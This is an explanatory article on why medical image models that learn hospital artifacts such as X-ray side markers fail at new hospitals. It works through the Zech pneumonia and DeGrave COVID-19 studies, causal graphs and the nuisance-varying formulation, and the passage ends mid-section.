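# Hospital artifacts as spurious correlations, and why medical predictors fail at new hospitals

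## Background: medical predictors, hospitals and changes in the data

A medical predictor is a computer program that estimates, from a scan, a tissue slide or a health record, how likely a patient is to have a certain disease or soon develop it. Developers build most of them with machine learning. They collect past cases with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the program (the "model") until its outputs match those diagnoses. The model often works well on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the cases but worse on patients from other hospitals. One possible cause is that scans and records carry traces of the hospital that produced them. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, a model can predict pneumonia fairly well from these traces alone, but its predictions go wrong at a hospital where the traces are linked to the disease in a different way.

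Medical predictors often perform worse on outside data. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) compared the scores of 86 published algorithms on the developers' own data and on outside data. Seventy scored lower on the outside data. Of these, 42 dropped by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, including 21 that dropped by at least 0.10. The reviewers looked for study features associated with a larger drop and found none.

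### How developers train and test a model

In a model that recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, the input x is the image, and the label y is the outcome the model has to predict, either pneumonia or no pneumonia.

Developers usually divide their patients at random into three groups. They use the training patients' images and labels to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. They use the tuning patients to choose between versions of the model, such as a larger and a smaller network. The published score comes from the test patients, who are meant to be set aside until every choice is final. In practice, teams often reuse the same test patients over successive rounds of development. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) warn in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that information about those patients then leaks into the design and makes the score unrealistic.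 Researchers also use the word "validation" inconsistently. Of the 201 papers on diagnosis from images that Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, 118 used the word for tuning, 74 for testing and 9 for both.

The most common performance measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one. A pneumonia model with an AUC of 0.90 puts nine in ten such pairs in the right order, while random guessing gets half of them right, for an AUC of 0.5. The AUC depends only on this order, so halving every probability the model gives doesn't change it.

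A second measure therefore matters too: calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% risk of pneumonia, about 20% have it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how much calibration can worsen without a steady fall in AUC. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted risk in 2001 was 5.6%, and observed mortality was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6% and observed mortality was 2.8%, so the risks a surgeon quoted from it to patients would have been almost three times too high on average. Its AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 over the period with no steady decline, so a surgeon who used it only to rank patients would not have noticed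 the problem.

An image model first turns an image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and then computes a prediction from that list in a short final step. Some numbers in the representation of a chest X-ray might rise with cloudiness in the lungs, others with the contrast setting of the machine. A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data so that others can reuse its representations for many tasks. A laboratory might take one that already handles tissue slides and train only the final step to detect a particular tumour, which needs much less labelled data. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out that this does not solve the hospital problem, because the representation can carry features unrelated to disease.

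A model's representation can contain information about the source hospital even when disease prediction hardly depends on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a foundation model for tissue slides. Zhang could identify the source hospital from UNI's representation with an AUC of 0.948. Filtering out most of the hospital information reduced that AUC to 0.579, not far from chance, but reduced the AUC for disease only from 0.982 to 0.961.

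### Environments, artifacts and shortcuts

An environment is the setting that data come from. It is usually a hospital, but sometimes a department or a single scanner. For example, the portable X-ray machine in an emergency ward and the fixed machine in the radiology department are different environments.

An artifact is a trace of the environment in an image or record that neither causes the disease nor results from it, such as the small letter that a technician places beside the patient to mark left or right. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists both these letters and chest drains among the features that have misled X-ray models. But a chest drain is not an artifact as defined here, because doctors insert it to treat the disease, for instance a collapsed lung. A model that relies on drains fails on untreated patients at any hospital,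 including the one that supplied the data.

Hospital artifacts can help predict a disease when its prevalence, the share of patients who have it, differs between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Any image detail that revealed the type of centre would therefore have helped predict cancer, even without any information about the tumour itself.

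The variable behind an artifact is a nuisance, written z; for the letter on the X-ray, z could be the style of marker that a hospital uses. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, give the idea a precise form. They write the probability of meeting a given label, nuisance and image together in environment D as

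p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y).

Here p(y) is the prevalence, and p(x | z, y) describes what X-rays look like for a given disease status and marker style. Neither has the subscript D, so both are the same in every environment. Only the middle term changes, which is how often each marker style appears among the sick and among the healthy. Prevalence also varies between real hospitals, as the ovarian figures show, but the formula holds it fixed to isolate the change that makes a useful clue misleading.

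A spurious correlation is an association between a nuisance and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. For example, if most of the pneumonia X-rays in a training set bear one hospital's marker, the marker is spuriously correlated with pneumonia in that set. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. This can only mean non-predictive in general, because the attribute predicts the label fairly well in the training data.

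A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses. The marker is a shortcut if covering it changes the model's pneumonia prediction.

Distribution shift is the broad term for any difference between the probability distribution of the training data and that of the data a model is used on. Castro and colleagues distinguish several kinds, including prevalence shift, a change in how common the disease is, and acquisition shift, a change in scanner or imaging protocol. They imagine a model trained on brain scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla machine. Doctors then use it with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines on a population with a different range of ages. Image quality, brain size and the mix of tumours all change at once, and it would be impossible to tell from a lower score alone which change caused it.

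### Internal and external testing

Internal testing uses unseen patients from the training hospitals, while external testing uses patients from other hospitals. A random split makes the internal test patients resemble the training patients, including in unwanted ways, so the same markers appear in about the same proportions and accompany the disease about as often.

*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström, 2024) gives an example from speech recordings. Researchers who want to detect an illness from the voice often record the patients in one room and the healthy volunteers in another. A model that only recognises the room will classify both the training and the test speakers correctly, because they were all recorded in the same two rooms. Adding more test speakers from the same rooms only makes the estimate of this inflated score more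 precise.

The mistake shows up only in data where room and illness are not correlated, and few developers look for such data. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, ran a keyword search over publications on clinical prediction models. Of the 4,354 from 2025, 604 (13.9%) mentioned an external test in the abstract, the highest share of any year since 2001.

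Models usually perform moderately worse on external data than on internal data, but the size of the gap varies widely. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, could compare internal and external results in 77 studies and found an average fall of 6%, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. A more recent review by Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, covers only six studies of CT and MRI models. The median AUC fell by about 0.03, but a median can hide larger changes. One model for neck fractures still caught 86% of them in an older group of accident patients, compared with 85% before, but the share of uninjured patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. Models that use other kinds of data have the same problem. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*,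 a review of models for intensive care, reports that AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients.

Not all of this is due to shortcuts. Patients who resemble one another are harder to rank, so AUC falls in a more uniform group even if the model relies only on real signs of disease. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68, which accounts for about a third of the drop. Good performance at an outside hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because a model that depends on an artifact will also pass there if the hospital happens to share the association between artifact and disease.

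### How this differs from overfitting

Overfitting is an older and better-known problem than reliance on hospital markers. An overfitted model relies on peculiarities of individual training patients, such as the exact outline of one patient's ribs. Because these peculiarities do not recur in other patients, the model scores poorly on the internal test and the developers discover the problem. A hospital's marker recurs in every new patient from that hospital, so a model that relies on it can still score well on the internal test.

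Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, build their classification of errors on this difference and illustrate it with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the experimenters changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had sorted the pictures by location, not shape. Nothing in the training pictures indicated that people intended it to use shape. Their medical example is a pneumonia model that had learned to identify hospital systems almost perfectly.

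The usual remedy for overfitting is more data, but here it matters where the data come from. Adding ten times as many patients from the same hospitals will make one man's ribs matter less to the model, but the marker will be exactly as informative as before. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that even very large datasets keep their systematic biases.

Internal scores also don't distinguish a good model from a bad one. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) draws on work about a problem that D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification, in which many different models score nearly the same on data like the training data but differ widely in real use. Something as trivial as the random numbers used to start training can affect which of these models a developer gets.

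### How to read a causal graph

Researchers draw causal graphs to explain why a marker predicts a disease that it does not affect. Each variable is a point, and arrows join some of the points. An arrow from A to B means that intervening to change A, while holding everything else fixed, would change the probabilities for B. Castro and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who looks at a scan and decides whether to refer the patient for a biopsy. The arrow runs from scan to decision because changing the scan could change the decision, but changing the decision would not change the scan. A table of past scans and referrals would show only that the two are associated.

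A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect at all on the other, which is a strong claim. The two variables can still be related in the data. They may be the ends of a chain, as when smoking damages the lungs and the damage causes a cough. They may also share an effect that determines who is in the data. Suppose that pneumonia and broken legs are unrelated in a town, but that either can put a person in hospital. An inpatient without a broken leg must be there for another reason, which makes pneumonia more likely. A dataset of inpatients therefore contains an association that does not exist in the town.

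The remaining possibility is a common cause. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 old and 1,000 young people, 800 of the old and 200 of the young have grey hair. Over some period, 10% of the old and 1% of the young break a hip, regardless of hair colour. The 1,000 grey-haired people then have 80 + 2 = 82 fractures, and the other 1,000 have 20 + 8 = 28. Grey-haired people have almost three times the risk, although neither grey hair nor hip fracture causes the other. Age affects both, and the association disappears among people of the same age group.

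Age affects both hair colour and the risk of fractures, so a model can learn to predict fractures from hair colour. Dyeing everybody's hair brown would ruin that model's predictions without preventing any fractures. In the graph for hospital artifacts, the hospital is the common cause, as age is here.

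## Two chest X-ray studies that exposed the failure

A 2018 study of pneumonia and a 2021 study of COVID-19 linked the poor performance of chest X-ray models on outside data to hospital artifacts. Both are early demonstrations, but models tested in 2026 still show the effect. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a tuberculosis model was nearly perfect on unseen X-rays from its own source but did much worse on two outside collections.

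### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network at Indiana University. They knew of no earlier study that had tested whether this kind of X-ray model still worked at outside hospitals.

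The prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% in the Mount Sinai data, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. One likely reason is that most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana patients were all outpatients.

The team trained the same type of network three times: on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together. They set aside a fifth of the patients at these two hospitals for internal testing and kept the Indiana X-rays for external testing. These are the AUCs for pneumonia:

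| Training data | Tested on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The best result, an AUC of 0.931, came from the pooled test set of NIH and Mount Sinai patients, but the same model reached only 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone. The pooled score is higher because the AUC compares pairs of patients, and pooling adds pairs from different hospitals. A model can get most of those right just by giving Mount Sinai X-rays higher scores. When both patients come from the same hospital, a feature that all of its X-rays share can't help distinguish them.

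Zech and colleagues tested how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia. They ranked the pooled test patients by hospital, without using the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. This figure follows almost directly from the difference in prevalence between the hospitals. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. So if we randomly pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH in roughly 73% of pairs, and the ranking is right. In another 25%, both are from the same hospital, which counts as half right and brings the total to about 0.86.

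The pooled model's high score would not have helped a doctor at Mount Sinai, who only compares Mount Sinai patients with one another. Among those patients, the pooled model's AUC was 0.805, practically the same as the 0.802 of the model trained on Mount Sinai data alone. With its yes-or-no threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the pooled model correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in the pooled test set. With the threshold set separately for each hospital, it cleared 45% at Mount Sinai and 23% at NIH.

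In Indiana the pooled model's AUC was 0.815, significantly below the internal estimate of 0.931. Still, 0.815 was higher than the same model's AUC within either training hospital, and higher than the AUC of either single-hospital model in Indiana. The failure was in the internal estimate, which would have led anyone who relied on it to expect much better performance in Indiana.

The predicted probabilities transferred even worse than the rankings. A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks vary about as widely as the true risks. The Mount Sinai model's predictions were far too spread out on NIH patients (slope 0.047), and the NIH model's were far too close together on Mount Sinai patients (slope 10.4).

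The pooled score may not come entirely from recognising the hospital. The model trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays reached 0.862 on the pooled set, although it could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer at NIH. Mount Sinai's patients were also sicker in other ways, and 46% of their X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 12% at NIH. A model that gives higher scores to sick-looking lungs would therefore separate the two hospitals to some extent without using any artifact.

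### Recognising the hospital from the image

A network can use the hospital as a clue only if it can tell which hospital an image came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this for X-rays, and it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. The metal letters marking left and right were strong clues, but the network could identify the hospital without them. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This suggested to them that networks could detect subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images.

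Even a single hospital contains several environments. Another network learned to tell whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, and made no mistakes in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department could also help predict pneumonia. The researchers found out how the network told the departments apart only when they looked through the images. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

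Newer networks identify where an image came from just as easily. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) found that a network could tell three mammogram datasets apart with an AUC of 0.9998, even with labels and markers cropped out and every image processed the same way.

But recognizing the hospital from an X-ray doesn't prove that the pneumonia model used that information. Neither does a drop in performance at a new hospital, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out. To test this, researchers have to change the suspected clue and check whether the model's predictions change.

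### Changing only the prevalence gap

Zech and colleagues varied how well a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, with equal prevalence among men and women. Only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. In the balanced group, prevalence was 5% at both hospitals. In the two most lopsided groups, it was 9.9% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other.

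The team then trained a network on each group in the same way and tested each network twice. The internal test used unseen patients from the two hospitals, with the same prevalence gap as in training. The external test used the Indiana X-rays. The July 2018 preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, gives the full results. The third column below shows the AUC of a ranking by hospital alone, calculated with simple arithmetic.

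| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | External AUC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

In the balanced group, knowing the hospital doesn't help predict pneumonia, and the internal and external results agree. As the gap in pneumonia rates between the hospitals grows in either direction, the internal AUC rises and the external AUC falls. If the networks trained on unbalanced data had become better at recognising pneumonia, at least part of the improvement should have appeared in the Indiana results.

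This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it rules out many other explanations. All five groups came from the same two hospitals, with the same scanners and labelling methods, so these cannot explain why the internal score rose with the gap in pneumonia rates. The last two rows also address the concern that Mount Sinai's patients simply look sicker, because the internal score still rose when NIH had more pneumonia.

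The external results are less certain than the internal ones because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps widely with that for the first row (0.552 to 0.730). The experiment shows that the internal gains did not carry over to Indiana. The shortcut probably also made the model worse there, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The imbalance between hospitals may have hurt the model in another way too. About 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia patients in the first row came from Mount Sinai, so the network was trained on hardly any pneumonia cases from NIH. This narrower training data could itself have hurt its performance elsewhere.

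### What the pneumonia study could not settle

The small number of Indiana cases also affects the first set of results. Three of the five comparisons between an internal and an external score showed a statistically significant drop: NIH to Mount Sinai, Mount Sinai to NIH, and the pooled model to Indiana. The two single-hospital models also scored lower in Indiana than at their own hospitals, by 0.025 and 0.046, but neither drop was significant. With only 39 cases, these two results are weak evidence either way. The interval for the NIH model in Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a large drop or none.

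The meaning of "pneumonia" also differed between the hospitals. In Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned the labels by hand. At the NIH, a program with handwritten rules labelled the reports. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained their own program on 405 reports, and it counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Even a model that doesn't rely on any artifact can therefore lose accuracy at a new hospital because the labels are defined differently there.

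A model can also score higher on outside data when the labels there are better. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) describes a network of the same design as Zech's, also trained on NIH data. Its average AUC over ten findings was 0.829 at NIH and 0.893 on an outside collection with cleaner labels, which several readers had agreed on. Over eight findings, its average AUC fell only slightly, from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 on a second outside collection. The decision thresholds transferred much less well. The model caught 42% of patients with fluid in the lungs at NIH, but under 1% in the second collection.

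Finally, Zech and colleagues did not write an analysis plan in advance, and they could not determine which features of the hospitals influenced the pneumonia predictions. The COVID-19 study went further in examining what influenced its predictions.

### COVID-19 detectors and their two sources of data

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee looked at where the teams got their data.

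COVID-19 cases usually came from a public collection on GitHub, whose X-rays were largely taken from figures in scientific articles. Patients without COVID-19 usually came from the same NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. That collection ends in 2015, so none of its patients could have had COVID-19, while 312 of the 408 GitHub images were positive. Almost any visible difference between the two collections would therefore have worked as a test for the disease. The imbalance was more extreme than in the most lopsided group of the pneumonia experiment.

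DeGrave and colleagues use the term "worst-case confounding" for data in which all positives come from one source and all negatives from another. Janizek told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that methods for weakening a spurious correlation do not work when the correlation is perfect. Such a training set contains no positive patients from the negative source, so a network cannot learn from it to tell source and disease apart. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that doctors rarely or never used such models to treat patients, partly because they had laboratory tests.

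To see what the models learned, the authors rebuilt the typical dataset from the GitHub and NIH images. They then built a second dataset that looked fairer because all its X-rays came from the Valencia region of Spain. However, its 1,596 positive images came from several hospitals, while its 96,270 negative images came from just one and from a different period. The authors trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a doctoral thesis that describes the work more fully, reports that networks trained on the GitHub and NIH images averaged an internal AUC of 0.992 and an external AUC of 0.76. Those trained on the Valencia images averaged 0.995 and 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the first group lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested externally.

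The gap did not depend on one type of network. All ten designs tested, including three that other teams had made specially for COVID-19, did much worse on the outside data. Differences in how visible the disease was did not fully explain the gap either. Articles tend to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas many of the Valencia patients had tested positive in a laboratory and might have had normal-looking lungs. With the Valencia data relabelled so that patients counted as positive only if a radiologist had also seen signs of COVID-19, a large gap remained, with an internal AUC of 0.973 and an external one of 0.74.

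A third dataset also supports the shortcut explanation. Its positive and negative X-rays came from the same Valencian hospitals and the same period, which left less of a shortcut to learn. It was only about a twentieth of the size of the second dataset, yet networks trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the GitHub and NIH images, compared with 0.70 for those trained on the larger one. The networks trained on the smaller dataset had an internal AUC of 0.79, which was 0.2 lower than with the larger dataset but a good guide to their external AUC.

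### Finding the image features that the models used

DeGrave and colleagues first used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted the letters marking left and right, the bottom corners of the image and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists normally use to look for COVID-19.

The second method was to train image-generating networks to alter negative X-rays until they could pass for positive ones, and vice versa. To do this, the networks had to change whatever distinguished the two groups. They made the lungs cloudier or clearer, and cloudiness is a real sign of disease. They also added and removed letters and changed the brightness along the borders. The COVID-19 models reliably classified the altered images as belonging to the opposite group, so the changes must have included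 most of what the models relied on.

The researchers then edited specific features by hand. They swapped the letters on one positive and one negative X-ray. This raised the model's odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 from roughly one in a million to about even. The positive patient's probability fell only from over 99.99% to about 99%, so other features still led the model to predict COVID-19. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and hardly any had as large an effect. They repeated the experiment on 20 randomly chosen X-rays and got a similar result.

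Shoulder position also affected the model's predictions. In the positive images, the shoulders tended to be at the very top. Copying a negative patient's shoulders into the top corners raised the model's odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, although they stayed below 1%.

Cropping out the letters did not solve the problem. When the researchers retrained their models on only the central 75% of each image, external performance did not improve. They suspect that the images contain so many redundant shortcuts that a model deprived of one uses another. Some shortcuts are spread over the entire image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a 2023 follow-up, found that contrast and sharpness alone could help separate positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists. Neither shortcut appeared in three datasets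 assembled by medical professionals.

### Shortcuts that survive external testing

An external test would catch some of the shortcuts in the COVID-19 data but not others. It would catch a model that relied on the direction from which the X-ray was taken. In the Valencia data, 58% of the images in the positive source were taken from the front, against 5% in the negative source. In the GitHub and NIH data the relation was reversed, with 26% in the positive source and 40% in the negative. A model that had learned from the Valencia data to associate this view with COVID-19 would therefore score worse on the other dataset.

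The patient's sex differs from the other shortcuts because it also works in the external test. In both datasets, the positive source had a smaller share of women than the negative one (36% against 44% in the first, and 43% against 51% in the second), and networks could recognise sex from the X-rays almost perfectly. A model that gave men higher scores would therefore do slightly better in both the internal and external tests, without looking for any sign of disease in the lungs. The gain is small because a ranking by sex alone has an AUC of only about 0.54 in each dataset. Some differences in the patients' position were also the same in both datasets, and the shoulder experiment suggests that these mattered more.

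DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. About half of the performance disappeared on outside data, and they reason that shortcuts common to both datasets must account for part of the rest. They did not measure how large that part was, so "minority" is a judgement. The warning about external testing doesn't depend on that judgement, because an AUC of 0.76 at a new hospital can still come partly from shortcuts, and the score alone doesn't show how much.

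An outside dataset may also be less independent than it seems. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) reports that 72% of a brain-scan dataset, supposedly from a single hospital, duplicated images in the public collection used for internal testing. The researchers had to remove the duplicates before they could use the dataset as an external test.

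## How an artifact comes to predict a disease it does not affect

A hospital's marker can predict pneumonia without affecting it, because both are related to the hospital. A causal graph makes this connection precise.

### The causal graph

The graph for hospital artifacts has five points: the hospital, the artifact, the disease, the visible signs of the disease and the image. An arrow runs from the hospital to the artifact, because the hospital's equipment and habits produce it. Another runs from the disease to its visible signs, such as cloudy lungs. Arrows also run from the artifact and the signs to the image, which shows both. A line without an arrowhead joins the hospital and the disease, because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others, for whatever reason. No arrow joins the artifact and the disease.

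Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, draw nearly the same graph for written records. In their hypothetical case, a research centre trains a program to find a diagnosis in doctors' notes from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their doctors write, and the program gives weight to irrelevant details such as formatting. Under this graph, the program depends on more than the clinical facts if its prediction would change had a doctor at a different hospital written up the same patient with the same diagnosis.

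Omitting the arrow between artifact and disease assumes that the artifact does not affect the disease. It is less safe to assume that the artifact does not affect the label. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A laboratory result would be the same, but a label from a radiologist's report might change because the radiologist looked at the image. If radiologists write "possible pneumonia" more often when an X-ray is badly exposed, the exposure affects the label even though it does not affect the disease.

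In the basic graph, artifact and disease are connected only through the hospital. Someone who already knows the hospital therefore learns nothing more about the disease from the artifact:

p(disease | hospital, artifact) = p(disease | hospital).

Within each hospital, artifact and disease are independent. In pooled data they are not, because the artifact reveals which hospital the patient came from.

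### An example with two hospitals

Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute X-rays of 1,000 patients. At A, 40% of the patients have pneumonia, compared with 1% at B, roughly the gap between Mount Sinai and NIH in the pneumonia study. Every X-ray from A has a marker in the corner, and no X-ray from B does.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (marker) | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
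| Hospital B (no marker) | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Pooled | 410 | 1,590 | 2,000 |

Every patient at hospital A has the marker, whether sick or healthy, and no patient at hospital B has it. Ranking patients by the marker therefore gives an AUC of 0.5 within either hospital. In the pooled data, however, a patient with the marker is 40 times as likely to have pneumonia as a patient without it.

To find the pooled AUC, pair a random sick patient with a random healthy one. The marker appears on the X-rays of 97.6% of the sick (400 of 410) and 37.7% of the healthy (600 of 1,590). In 60.7% of pairs, only the sick patient has it, and the ranking is right. In 38.3%, both patients have it or neither does, which counts as half right. The total is 0.607 + 0.192, or about 0.80. The calculation simplifies to

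AUC = 0.5 + ½ · [p(marker | sick) − p(marker | healthy)].

So a rule that ignores the lungs puts four in five pairs in the right order. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 for the same reason when they ranked real patients by hospital.

An artifact can predict disease without identifying the hospital perfectly. Suppose the marker appears on 90% of X-rays at hospital A and 10% at hospital B, regardless of disease, and that 40% of patients at A and 1% at B have pneumonia. If we pool 1,000 patients from each hospital, 361 of the 1,000 with the marker have pneumonia, compared with 49 of the 1,000 without it. The marker's AUC for pneumonia is still 0.74.

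### Why the disease is more common in one hospital's data

The most obvious reason is that hospitals treat different patients. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and older than those at NIH, with an average age of 63 compared with 47.

Selection can make disease rates differ between two hospitals' datasets even if their patients are alike. Castro and colleagues give the example of skin cancer, where doctors take a biopsy only if a mole looks suspicious. Biopsied moles are therefore cancerous more often than moles seen in routine examinations. If one hospital contributed photographs of biopsied moles and another contributed photographs from routine examinations, any difference between their cameras would help predict cancer.

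The way X-rays are labelled can associate an artifact with a disease even when the disease is equally common at every hospital. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, imagine a language model that labels X-rays from radiologists' reports and works better in English than in Spanish. Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia at both an English-speaking and a Spanish-speaking hospital, but the language model misses half the cases at the Spanish-speaking one. The recorded prevalence is then 20% at the first hospital and 10% at the second. An image model trained on these labels fits them better if it gives lower pneumonia scores to X-rays with the Spanish-speaking hospital's artifacts, even though pneumonia is just as common there. This would also improve its results on an internal test, because the test labels contain the same errors.

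How researchers select cases for a dataset can link an artifact to a disease even within a single hospital. Castro and colleagues warn that this can happen when both the image and the diagnosis affect which cases are included, as in a curated benchmark. For example, a hospital might use an old and a new scanner for 500 patients each, with 50 sick patients in each group. If the curators discard 400 poor images of healthy patients from the old scanner but keep every sick patient because sick patients are scarce, half of the remaining patients from the old scanner are sick, compared with a tenth of those from the new one. The basic graph has no path for this association, so it needs an extra point for selection, with arrows to it from both the scanner and the disease.

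### The nuisance-varying family

Puli and colleagues call the set of all data distributions that fit their formula

p_D(y, z, x) = p(y) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, y),

a "nuisance-varying family". Its members differ only in the middle factor, which is how common the marker is among the sick and among the healthy.

In the two-hospital example, changing the prevalence at each hospital while keeping 410 sick patients among the 2,000 gives other members of the same family:

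| Prevalence at A | Prevalence at B | Marker among the sick | Marker among the healthy | AUC from ranking marked patients higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 97.6% | 37.7% | 0.80 |
| 20.5% | 20.5% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 40% | 2.4% | 62.3% | 0.20 |

The marker's AUC depends only on the factor that changes between rows. The same rule works well in the first row, does no better than guessing in the second, and does worse than guessing in the third, although pneumonia looks the same on the X-rays in all three.

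The formula holds the prevalence p(y) fixed, but prevalence is 20.5% in the pooled data and 40% at hospital A, so it changes if doctors use the model only there. Puli and colleagues show how to correct for this when the new prevalence is known. Developers give each sick training patient a weight of 0.40/0.205, or about 1.95, and each healthy one a weight of 0.60/0.795, or about 0.75, which raises the prevalence in the weighted data to 40%. The weights don't change how common the marker is among the sick or among the healthy, so the spurious correlation remains.

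A change in p(x | z, y) is harder to deal with. Jones and colleagues describe regions that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the same diagnosis looks different in each region. If a new hospital used A's marker but saw patients at an earlier stage of pneumonia, when the signs are fainter, a model could do worse there for reasons unrelated to the marker. Jones and colleagues doubt that anything short of collecting better data can correct such differences in general.

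The family also requires every value of the nuisance to occur at least occasionally among both the sick and the healthy. The early COVID-19 data violated this condition because one source had no positive patients.

### Site artifacts, treatment traces and patient traits

Puli's formula describes how often z accompanies y but not why. It applies to both corner markers and chest drains, although they have different places in the causal graph. A drain treats a collapsed lung, so one arrow runs from the collapsed lung to the drain and another from the drain to the image. This path does not pass through the hospital, so the association exists within each hospital as well as in pooled data.

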